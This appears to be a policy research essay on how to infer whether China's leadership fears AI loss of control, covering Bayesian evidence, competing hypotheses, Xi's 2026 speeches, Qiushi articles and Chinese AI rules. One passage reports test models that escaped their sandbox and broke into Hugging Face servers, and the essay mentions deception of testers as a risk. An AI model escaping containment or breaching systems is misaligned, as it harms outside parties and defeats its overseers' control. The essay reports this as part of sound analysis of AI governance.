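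Even a costly signal may not separate sincere states from insincere ones if both have enough to gain from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs are a poor signal here because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from preventing an attack while it is still building the AI, so it will accept any cost the restrained state would. Intentions can also change when new people take office or when overwhelming power comes within reach. Patell and Guest still see some value in diplomatic statements as noisy evidence, and they note that adversaries who are unsure whether AI could bring such power at all need less reassurance.

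The same reasoning applies to Chinese promises about how China would use superintelligence. That reasoning is less of an obstacle to finding out whether the leaders fear losing control of AI. Leaders who did not fear this might pretend to, hoping that Americans would slow down, but holding back their own best models to make the pretense convincing would defeat their purpose.

### Indices, which are harder to fake

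In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes signals as things an actor can send easily, and indices as evidence of how the actor will behave that is hard to fake, because faking it would take too much sacrifice or because it is too much a part of what the actor is. When a nervous man says he is calm, his words are a signal and his shaking hands are an index. For a government, indices might include which officials it promotes, or what its army practises when it believes nobody is watching.

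Most of what China's government does about AI is directed at Chinese companies and officials, not foreigners. This domestic conduct is useful evidence because nobody staged it for a foreign audience. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the related point that not all signals are intentional.

But it is often unclear what the conduct is an index of, especially with AI, because the same chips and models have so many uses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. A satellite photograph of a new data centre shows that somebody wants computing power, but not whether they want it for running chatbots, designing drugs or trying to build AGI. An index can also lose its value once the government knows that others rely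 on it. For example, if foreign analysts count AI safety institutes, officials can open more of them.

How an action is interpreted also depends on the observer. In separate work on how states judge an adversary's intentions, Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organizational interests affect which indicators people find credible. She expects political leaders and intelligence services to differ on this. For example, a diplomat who has spent years talking to Chinese officials may give weight to their tone, while an analyst who counts missiles may give weight to the missile count, and the two could reach opposite views of Beijing from the same evidence.

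### How far should one piece of evidence move an estimate?

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare a speech with an act on one scale. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival explanation. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates about China.

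Suppose an observer is 30 percent confident that the leaders take loss of control seriously. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A senior official then gives a speech on the danger. The observer puts the probability of such a speech at 0.9 if the leaders are serious and 0.6 if they are not, since officials often say such things anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are about 0.64, and the observer's confidence rises to 39 percent.

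Suppose instead that the government blocks the release of a leading Chinese model on safety grounds. The observer thinks a serious leadership would do this with a probability of only 0.4, because it would be expensive and the occasion might not arise, and an unserious leadership with a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 8, so the new odds are about 3.4, and the observer's confidence that the leadership is serious rises from 30 to 77 percent.

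The same figures show how much the observer should infer when these things do not happen:

| What the observer sees | Probability if leaders are serious | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| No speech | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| A blocked release | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |
| No blocked release | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |

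A speech that almost any government would give says little when it comes and quite a lot when it doesn't. With the blocked release it is the other way round. A year in which Beijing blocks nothing should therefore reduce confidence only a little, while one clear case should raise it a great deal. (The "no speech" row does assume that serious leaders would talk. If they were more likely to hide a danger than to announce it, 0.9 would be too high and silence would mean less.)

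The result for the blocked release depends heavily on the 0.05 probability of such a blocking under an unserious leadership. A government might block a model because it answered questions about Tiananmen, because its makers had fallen out with a powerful official, or because it ran on banned foreign chips. The authorities could describe any of these as a matter of *anquan*, and an English report might then say that they had acted on "safety grounds". If the probability is 0.2 instead, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and confidence rises only to 46 percent. Interpreting such an event would therefore mostly mean finding out why it happened.

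An observer's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand. With the ratio back at 8, the same blocked release would move one observer from 10 percent to 47 percent and another from 60 percent to 92 percent. They would still disagree about Beijing, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. Experts who disagree after a new Chinese measure may likewise differ in their earlier beliefs rather than in how they read the measure.

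### Why five speeches are not five pieces of evidence

Multiplying the ratios for repeated speeches would overstate the evidence, because any government could then prove its sincerity by giving enough speeches. If each speech has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios for five speeches would give about 7.6, which is almost as strong as the blocked release and would take the observer from 30 to 76 percent. Ten speeches would take the observer to 96 percent.

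The mistake is to treat the speeches as independent. The observer needs the probability of the second speech given the first. Officials repeat a set formulation whether the leaders who approved it were frightened or merely polite. If a second speech then has a probability of 0.95 in either case, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the observer should stay at 39 percent. If repetition is slightly more likely under a serious leadership, say 0.95 against 0.90, the second speech raises confidence to about 40 percent.

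A speech adds information when it departs from the script, for example by naming a new danger or by coming from an office that loses budget or authority if others believe it. Acts can also depend on one another. If a central decision leads to a regulation, three technical standards and a dozen provincial plans, an analyst who counts these as sixteen signs of concern has counted the same decision sixteen times. The provincial plans are still useful because they show whether the decision was carried out.

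### Several explanations at once

The example so far has only two possibilities, serious or not serious. In practice, "the leaders fear loss of control" is one of several quite different explanations. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, designed a method for such cases called analysis of competing hypotheses and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely, collect evidence that fits it, and don't notice that the evidence fits the other explanations equally well.

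Heuer's remedy is a table with all the plausible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Analysts work along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help them choose between explanations, however striking it is. Heuer compared it to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. At the end, analysts favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

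A small version for AI could look like this. The acts are hypothetical and the entries are rough judgements.

| Act | Leaders fear loss of control | Leaders fear dissent | A ministry wants more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister warns foreign delegates about AI | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Companies must register chatbots before release | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| The leadership halts a model that passed every political check | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
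| A body outside the ministry gets the power to halt models | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Only the third row favours the leaders' fear of losing control over both rival explanations. The first two rows are consistent with that fear but don't favour it over both rivals, though someone who filled in only that column might take them as plenty of evidence for it. The fourth row counts against the ministry's ambition as an explanation but doesn't help decide between the two fears.

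The method cannot find an explanation that nobody wrote down, and more than one of the explanations here can be true. For example, leaders can fear both dissent and runaway AI while a ministry uses both fears to enlarge its staff. The table is most useful for deciding which facts to look for next.

### The identification problem

Some rival explanations predict the same conduct, so no amount of tabulating that conduct can decide between them. This is called the identification problem, and it arises because different mixes of belief, value and competence can produce the same act.

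A simple rule shows how it arises. Suppose a government regulates AI whenever the probability of a disaster times the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of regulating:

regulate if probability × loss > cost

Suppose regulating AI means a loss of 10, in whatever units the government uses. One leadership thinks a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 200. Another thinks it is quite likely but would be bearable, with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 40. Both have an expected loss of 20 from the disaster, which is more than the loss from regulating, so both regulate. Their rules could be identical, so an outsider who saw only the rules could not tell whether the leadership had in mind something close to a catastrophe or something like a wave of fraud or a bad power cut.

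A ministry may also regulate when neither description fits. Suppose its officials put the probability at 0.02 and the loss at 100, for an expected loss of only 2. The rule costs 10, but companies pay that, and the ministry gains staff and authority that it values at 15. The ministry will therefore issue the rule, and perhaps justify it with a frightening scenario.

Failure to regulate is just as hard to interpret. Under the rule, the losses from regulating include whatever the government gives up by slowing AI down, and a leadership that expects AGI to settle its rivalry with the United States will think that loss very large. It might put the expected loss from a disaster at 40, twice as much as either leadership above, and the loss from delay at 50. It would then leave AI unregulated despite fearing it more than they do. A leadership that saw AI as better office software, with little to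 fear or gain from it, might also leave it unregulated.

### Manski on choices and expectations

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that choices alone are not enough to show what people want when they are unsure of the results of their actions. A choice then reflects both what people want and what they expect to happen, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choice.

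He demonstrates this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money. The other accepts, and both are paid accordingly, or refuses, and neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines proposers with two kinds of preference and three kinds of expectation. Some want only to maximize their own money, while the others care equally about both players' takings. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

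| What the proposer expects of the other player | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of accepting nothing, rising to certain acceptance at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| No chance of accepting nothing, rising to certain acceptance at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| No chance of accepting nothing, rising to certain acceptance only at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half. The selfish proposer in the bottom row does so out of greed and caution. This proposer thinks an offer of $50 has a 50 percent chance of success, and it leaves $50 for the proposer, so it is worth $25 on average. An offer of $25 would leave $75 but would succeed only a quarter of the time, so it is worth $18.75.

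Manski notes that economists usually get around this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. He finds this assumption implausible in most settings, because people trying to forecast the future face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. It can also produce serious errors. In earlier work on why young people stay in education, he found that if researchers wrongly assumed that students considered their own ability when estimating the returns, they might conclude from the students' choices that the students did not care about the returns at all.

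Foreign analysts of China can make the same mistake, misjudging its leaders' values because they are wrong about what those leaders expect. Suppose an American analyst expects superintelligence within three years and assumes that informed people in Beijing do too. The analyst sees light regulation of the most advanced models and concludes that China's leaders don't care about catastrophe. But they may care a great deal and not expect superintelligence for another thirty years.

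Manski's solution is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. Researchers have collected such probabilities for job losses, income and stock market returns. They cannot survey the Politburo, and its members would have reasons not to answer honestly.

### Adding the possibility of error

Manski's proposers pursue their goals competently, even if their expectations may be odd, but real leaders also make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem gets much worse once an observer allows for such mistakes. They study how a machine could learn what humans want by watching them, but their argument applies to anyone who infers goals from conduct.

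They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* describes what the person wants. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy *π*, which is what the person would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer tries to work backwards from *π* to *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows *π* perfectly. It doesn't help, because for any behaviour and any goal whatsoever there is some planner that connects them. At least three absurd accounts always fit:

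- The person has no goals, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the only goal is to do exactly what he or she does.
- The person wants the opposite of that and always picks the worst means of getting it.

Choosing the simplest account of people's actions does not reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate an account. They prove that, for any reasonable choice of programming language, the absurd accounts are about as short as any account can be. They also prove that reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what people want from the exact reverse. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has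 to specify when people are biased and by how much.

For a government, then, a poor outcome has at least two explanations. Suppose a leadership lets companies release powerful models with few checks. It may be competent and place growth above safety, or it may value safety highly but be bad at securing it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Watching the leadership for another ten years would not, in principle, show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the leadership would ever do.

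People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", ideas about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which did not come from observation alone. Analysts of China need such assumptions too. It is fairly safe to assume that the leaders want to stay alive and in power, and that they usually choose means they think will work. It is much less safe to assume that anyone who understood AGI would act as an AI safety researcher in California would. Assumptions of this second kind settle the conclusion before the analyst looks at the evidence. An analyst who makes this one will count every Chinese departure from Californian advice as proof of ignorance, while one who assumes that Beijing never blunders will interpret every mistake as part of a clever plan.

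### What narrows the range

Under a few modest assumptions, some kinds of evidence can rule out many of the remaining explanations. The best-known kind in economics is the choices a person makes as prices change. The economist Paul Samuelson showed that observing the same shopper at several sets of prices can put limits on what that shopper would choose at others. Manski says that researchers rarely get such data and that this was more a thought experiment than a practical proposal. But governments do face changing trade-offs. If a leadership keeps a safety rule when the resulting losses rise from 10 to 15 units and drops it when they reach 25, it valued the rule at somewhere between 15 and 25. The CAC's softening of its 2023 draft rules on chatbots is a small example.

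The two leaderships that both expected a loss of 20 would drop the rule at the same cost, so changing its cost would not tell them apart, but a choice about emergency response would. Suppose an emergency service costs 10 and reduces the damage by 30 whenever a disaster occurs. The leadership that puts the probability of disaster at 0.1 expects the service to save 3 and declines it, while the one that puts it at 0.5 expects it to save 15 and buys it. Spending on emergency response is therefore a better guide than a general rule on AI to how likely leaders think a disaster is, provided they would not have wanted the service for other reasons.

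A shock can also help distinguish the two leaderships. Suppose an AI accident abroad convinces both that the probability is 0.6. The one that feared a loss of 200 now expects to lose 120, while the one that feared a loss of 40 expects to lose 24. If a much stricter rule would bring a loss of 50, only the first will adopt it. Reactions in the first days or weeks are probably the most informative, since officials have had less time to agree on a position. But a shock seldom changes only one belief. ChatGPT gave Chinese leaders reason to think, in the same month, that AI was more powerful, more dangerous and more firmly under American control, so their response reflects some mixture of the three.

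Comparing technologies helps in a different way, because the decision-makers stay roughly the same. If a ministry demands licences for nine out of ten new technologies, the probability that it demands one for AI is about 0.9 even if nobody there is worried about AI. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If the ministry has left most new technologies alone, an AI licence is much stronger evidence that it is worried about AI. Kyle Chan makes a similar comparison between fuels when he argues that worry about imports cannot explain the move away from coal. For AI, the useful comparisons are with other technologies that could cause rare and very large accidents, such as nuclear power or research on dangerous viruses.

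Private records come closest to the answers Manski wanted from his surveys. Minutes, internal forecasts and unpublished orders can show what leaders told one another when they did not expect foreigners to read it. These records can also mislead, because officials flatter their superiors in private, ministries exaggerate threats to win funding, and people who leak documents usually choose them for a purpose. Historians often wait decades for the files that show whether outsiders judged a government correctly. Still, one internal plan that assumed a date for AGI and budgeted for what might go wrong by then would reveal more about the leaders' expectations than a long list of regulations, because it would show the probability and the loss separately.

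## What have Xi Jinping and other senior officials said about AI risk?

No internal plan of that kind is public for AI. Outsiders have a short series of statements by Xi and the Politburo, beginning in 2018, and a minister's essay and some articles in the Party press. Xi's warnings grew more specific over the next eight years, and in July 2026 he spoke publicly of preventing loss of control over AI. But much of the surrounding language repeated earlier official wording.

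### From "potential" risks to apparent ones

The Politburo held a study session on AI in October 2018. The published summary is mostly about what China stood to gain from AI, which Xi called an important lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He also asked officials to study and prevent 潜在风险 (potential risks) and to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable and controllable), the formula from the 2017 plan. He wanted research on law, ethics and social effects, but didn't name any specific way AI might go wrong.

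The Politburo's April 2023 sentence on general AI said little about which risks officials were to prevent. The Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 is more informative. The committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* (safety or security) in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, biological security and cybersecurity. It addressed generative AI separately, in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion. This placement suggests that the leadership's concerns about AI extended beyond unwelcome speech. The next month, Sheehan (2024) judged that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

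At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver won't feel comfortable accelerating without knowing that the brakes work. On this view, safety measures allow a country to develop AI quickly, rather than giving it a reason to stop.

In April 2025 the Politburo studied AI again. In 2018 it had studied the state of the technology and its trends, and this time it studied how to strengthen AI's "development and regulation". Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which goes further than asking them to study potential risks. Leaders who order an emergency system presumably think an emergency is possible, but one line in a summary doesn't show how likely they think it is or what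 they would spend.

In January 2026, Xi called AI "epoch-making", which is a judgement about its power, not its dangers. He also raised the danger of losing control at a Politburo study session that month, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. That warning, however, was about future technologies in general.

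He was blunter on 8 July, in a speech to the country's scientists. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a briefing from a policy research firm, quotes him calling AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" and concludes that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The 2018 wording, which called the risk "potential", supports this. But it is a small piece of evidence. Officials in many countries call new technologies double-edged swords, and the speech was upbeat overall, so the case for a change of tone rests mainly on the words "increasingly apparent".

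### The Shanghai speech, in two languages

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. Arcesati points out that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came at Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of those. This time officials published the full text in Chinese and English. Near the end of the English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

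Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. Xi may have used the phrase about AI in private for years without it appearing in a summary. The change may therefore be partly in what officials chose to publish, which would still be notable.

The Chinese sentence is somewhat stronger than the English one. Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted the two versions side by side. In the Chinese, which uses the construction 越……越 ("the more … the more"), Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to guard against loss of control (防范失控). The English keeps the advice but omits the link between speed and danger. Xi said in the same sentence that faster progress also makes it more important to judge the degree (尺度) of regulation precisely, which could be a warning against strict rules as much as against lax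 ones.

Elsewhere, the English makes Xi sound more worried than the Chinese does. In Chinese, he said that China 坚持发展和安全并重, meaning it gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The English version, that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", omits the equal weight given to development.

The shorter official versions of the speech leave out loss of control. These are *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a fairly long English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a brief Xinhua news report. The same day, a Xinhua commentator (2026) explained the speech to Chinese readers in *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步*, an article on AI's benefits to humanity.

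| Version | "Inherent and secondary risks" | "Always under human control" | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, both languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign ministry's English summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xinhua's English report | No | Yes | No |
| Xinhua's Chinese commentary | Yes | No, only "safe and controllable" | No |

The ministry kept the older phrase. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi had already asked developers to keep AI under human control, and the monitoring, warning and emergency systems he listed in Shanghai came from his April 2025 remarks. The ministry's drafters probably dropped the newer phrase to shorten the text, not to censor it. They cut most of Xi's closing passage, along with his references elsewhere to the steam engine and to AI as a fine horse that must gallop both fast and steadily. But they evidently did not think every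 version had to include loss of control. If Beijing had added the phrase mainly to impress foreigners, the ministry that deals with them would probably have kept it.

In the full text, Xi mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, and he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those comparisons imply enormous economic change, but none of those technologies could pursue goals of its own. His new promises all concerned spreading the technology. Developing countries would get 5,000 training places over five years, regional groupings would get centres for applying AI, and 30 countries would get a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He announced no new spending on testing dangerous models and no limit on building them.

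### What are "inherent and secondary risks"?

In the Shanghai speech Xi also asked countries to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险, which the official translators render as "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent (内生, "arising from within") risks are faults in the model itself, such as inventing facts, while secondary (衍生, "derived") risks come from using it, such as unemployment caused by a model that works perfectly. Arcesati thinks the distinction could be a sign that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, was struck by how prominent safety was in the speech. She says leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly along with other topics.

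Chinese writers who have since explained the phrase don't support Arcesati's suggestion very clearly. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in a *People's Daily* article of 1 December on making AI development safe and controllable (*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*), counted invented answers, misuse of data and deepfakes as inherent risks or risks of application. He put loss of control with malicious misuse, as a cause of secondary risks to public safety and ethics. On his account, "inherent" refers mainly to fairly ordinary faults, and loss of control belongs in the other category. But Zhang heads the academy of social sciences in Guangxi, a southern region, and he was writing under his own name, not for the Central Committee. The phrase is probably broad enough for officials to put the same danger in either category.

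"Human control" is about as open to interpretation. Two days before the speech, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of people"), an essay by the pseudonymous Wen Ping (2026). Xi similarly said AI should be humanity's "trusted tool". Arcesati, probably referring to this essay, thinks the Party may be leaning towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. Someone who let an obedient AI assistant make every decision would have lost control in this sense. Western researchers who talk about loss of control usually mean that the AI has stopped obeying.

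The same problem comes up with "value alignment" (价值对齐), which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what people want. In August, Wei Liang (2026) wrote in *People's Daily* that alignment urgently needed a solution. His article, *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案*, presents Xi's speech as a Chinese plan for governing AI. Wei knew the field was moving fast, writing that the best models were "superhuman" in some areas and that the length of certain software tasks they could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Yet he raised alignment in a passage on ethics, next to a warning about people becoming emotionally dependent on human-like chatbots. He put AI's growing autonomy in a separate passage, as a "potential challenge" to humanity's standing.

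### Chen Yixin's six risks

In an essay of 13 September for an outlet of the CAC, the internet regulator, security minister Chen was much less ambiguous about what he feared. Halter (2026) notes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, the introduction to a French translation, that Chen invoked Xi's thought on making China a "cyber power" and reused wording from the Shanghai speech. The six risks he listed concern political security, cyberattack, espionage, foreign monopoly of the technology, social governance and war.

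Foreign press reports concentrated on the first risk. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, singled out the threat to the political regime. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen worried that hostile use of AI could undermine China's political system and official ideology and reveal weak points in critical systems. The first four risks are all things an adversary might do with AI, and the sixth also requires an adversary. An AI system that acts against everyone's wishes does not fit easily under any of these headings.

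The order of Chen's list is weak evidence that he thinks AI propaganda is more dangerous than an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. He never said he was listing the risks from most to least serious. Xi's general doctrine on national security has described political security as the foundation of all other security since 2014, so a security minister would put it first in an essay on almost any subject. The order does show that Chen treated AI as a new tool in familiar struggles and fitted it into a doctrine that predates ChatGPT.

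Halter reads the essay as a sign that the Communist Party worries most about AI weakening its hold on politics, and notes that Chen could have stopped at a plea for global governance. The title of Halter's piece calls this "Xi's great fear", which goes further than the evidence. Xi's speech two months earlier discussed AI risk without naming political security, even though he too was addressing both Chinese and foreign audiences.

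### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The most alarming sentence in these texts comes from an article by Qing Yuan (2026) rather than from Xi. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), appeared on 16 November in issue 22 of *Qiushi*. Qing wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and there might even be major risks to human survival.

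In English, an intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself faster and faster until it far surpasses humans. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the article fits the stronger meaning better. Qing had already described AI as capable of "autonomous iteration" and said that advanced agents showed signs of continuing to evolve on their own in ways that ordinary assessments could not predict. Together with goals that depart from human expectations, this is close to the standard argument of Western safety researchers, and a writer thinking only about censorship would be unlikely to arrive at it.

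Writers for the journal's website already knew this argument. On 24 July it published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), about an incident at OpenAI. Researchers had relaxed the safety limits on two models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks, but had not given them direct access to the internet. The models found a way online, inferred that the model-sharing company Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong explained that a system can do this without malice if it has a goal and enough tools. He also cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover are mostly people projecting their own behaviour onto machines. He then blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

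In November Qing similarly went from warning of danger to discussing diplomacy. The sentence on human survival ends a paragraph on risks that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing uses it to argue that no country can manage alone, then criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Qing's proposals were modest. A companion piece on the *Qiushi* website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), lists safety red lines, warning and emergency systems, room for industry to experiment, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It doesn't propose slowing AI development. Starting with easier subjects is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals, but a writer who expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably have shown more urgency.

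The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, so the journal's editors would not carelessly print a sentence about human extinction. Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, Qing Yuan appears to be a pen name, and nothing in the article shows which office, if any, backs it. The article quotes Xi several times but does not attribute the extinction sentence to him, because he said nothing like it in the speech Qing was quoting.

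On 27 November the journal's website repeated the sentence word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article summarizing the challenges Qing had described. By then foreign readers had noticed the original, so the repetition suggests that nobody senior had objected, but it isn't further evidence that the leadership is alarmed. The website credits the same two people with planning both November follow-ups and with editing Zhong's commentary in July, so much of this material may reflect the interests of a small editorial team.

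### Alarm, Party control or a bid for leadership?

Specialists have explained these statements in roughly three ways. Trivium China attributes them to Xi's growing worry about AI itself, while Halter attributes them to the Party's worry about its own hold on power. Lu and two other contributors to the DigiChina forum put more weight on China's hopes of leading the world in AI governance.

Xi's phrase 防范失控 (guarding against loss of control) suggests that he was worried about AI escaping human control, and not only about keeping chatbots obedient. He also used the older word "controllable", which would have been enough if he had wanted only obedience. He linked the need for safeguards to the speed of progress, which supports the same reading, as does the fact that he had warned Politburo members in January and scientists on 8 July, before he addressed foreign delegates in Shanghai. However,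 he told the same Shanghai audience to encourage open source, and a leader who thought that the next Chinese model might escape control would have a strong reason to hesitate before doing that. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China observes that the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more powerful, and that Xi still wasn't ready to give them up.

Chen's essay is the best evidence for the second reading, but it comes from the minister whose job is to protect the Party. That reading also doesn't easily explain *Qiushi*'s sentence about AI developing its own goals. Leaders could fear AI itself while also fearing for the Party, since an AI that nobody can direct would also be outside the Party's control.

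The third reading explains the setting of the Shanghai speech very well. Xi was launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, offering help to poorer countries, and asking everyone to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is Beijing's usual complaint about American technology controls. Schaefer describes the organization as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, adds that the speech's language is not aimed at policymakers in Washington, who are likely to dismiss it. The English translation's extra emphasis on safety also fits this reading.

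Lu attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, she writes, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she argues, Beijing needs to show that it shares international concerns if it wants to be a credible leader. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. But being close to the frontier would also make a sincere leadership more worried, because a dangerous model might now be Chinese. The timing therefore fits both the first and third readings and can't help us choose between them.

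Xi's words show that the idea of AI escaping human control has reached China's top leader. But he has not said publicly when he expects machines to outthink people, how likely he thinks a disaster is, or what he would give up to prevent one. Arcesati finds it unclear, from the speech and other policy signals, whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that the international AI safety community does.

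She suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. Schaefer was more definite in July, predicting that China would soon test models' capabilities more heavily before release and set stricter rules on what companies may release. The content of those tests would matter more than their number. A government worried about loss of control would test whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself, while one worried about dissent could test only what the model says about Tiananmen.

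## What do China's AI rules show about the risks it takes seriously?

So far, the tests that Chinese companies must pass before releasing an AI model are almost entirely about what the model says. Officials and experts in China have also written at length about models that deceive their testers, help terrorists or escape human control, but mostly in documents that companies don't have to obey. This split is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the number of its AI rules, because binding rules take up officials' time and burden companies the government wants to succeed, while guidance does little of either.

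### What the binding rules cover

China has no general AI law. Since 2022 the CAC, often together with other ministries, has regulated one type of AI service after another.

| Rule and starting date | What a company must do | Main harms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | File the algorithm if the service can sway public opinion; let users turn off personal recommendations | Unwelcome content, addictive design, unfair treatment of customers and couriers |
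| Deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media), January 2023 | Verify users' identities; label convincing fakes | Disinformation, fraud, misuse of people's faces and voices |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file the model before offering it to the public | Political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy |
| Content labelling, September 2025 | Add visible labels to AI-made content and hidden ones to the file | Deception |
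| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Nothing new that is specific to AI | Cybersecurity in general |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Keep AI partners away from minors | Emotional dependence, harm to children |
| Opinions on agents, May 2026 | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; leave final decisions to users | Poisoned data, software flaws, "operational loss of control" |

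Two of these measures are weaker than they look. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Cybersecurity Law now has language on monitoring and assessing AI risk. But the law gives that task to the state and sets no test for companies to run. The text on agents is a set of "implementation opinions", in which ministries set goals for officials and companies but create no new penalties.

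The rule on who must file is the best clue to what the regulators had in mind. It covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could spread opinions or bring people together to act, so even a mediocre chatbot has to file if it has a large audience. A model that could help to design a virus does not have to file if its developer keeps it in the laboratory, because the 2023 measures exempt anyone who doesn't offer generative AI to the public in China. That exemption makes sense if the regulators worried about what the public reads and wanted to leave researchers alone. It would be strange if they mainly feared runaway AI, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test.

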